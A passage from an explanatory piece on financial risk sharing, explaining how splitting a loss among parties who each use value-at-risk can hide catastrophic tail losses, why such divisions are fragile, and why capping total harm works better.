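When parties divide a loss among themselves, the probabilities they ignore can add up, so three parties who each ignore 1% can together ignore 3%, and ten can ignore 10%. Dividing the loss can't lower total CVaR if everyone averages over the same share of worst outcomes, because CVaR is subadditive. The contract that keeps the catastrophe out of each party's value-at-risk triples their total CVaR.

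With enough parties, a group can hide losses of any size in the probabilities its members ignore. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) notes that an efficient division exists only if those probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose a hundred parties each ignore 1%, and every year they draw lots to choose one party that pays a large sum to the other 99. Each party would ignore its own 1% chance of losing and report a gain. Raising the sum would increase every reported gain, so no division is efficient. The same paper shows that divisions in which everyone's loss rises together, as in the solar contract, are never efficient for parties of this kind.

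Such schemes are also fragile. If the chance of a software fault turned out to be 1.1% instead of 1%, the developer's value-at-risk would jump from zero to 300. Embrechts and colleagues show that when any of the parties uses value-at-risk, generally no efficient division is robust to small errors in the model.

They conclude that some regulation of risk sharing is important where value-at-risk is the rule. That may be hard to do, because a contract that makes each company pay for its own failures looks reasonable and gives each company a reason to be careful. A simpler remedy is to apply the limit to the total harm before anyone divides it. The residents suffer the grid failure in 3% of years whoever pays, so a 1% chance constraint on their losses would reject the system under all three contracts.
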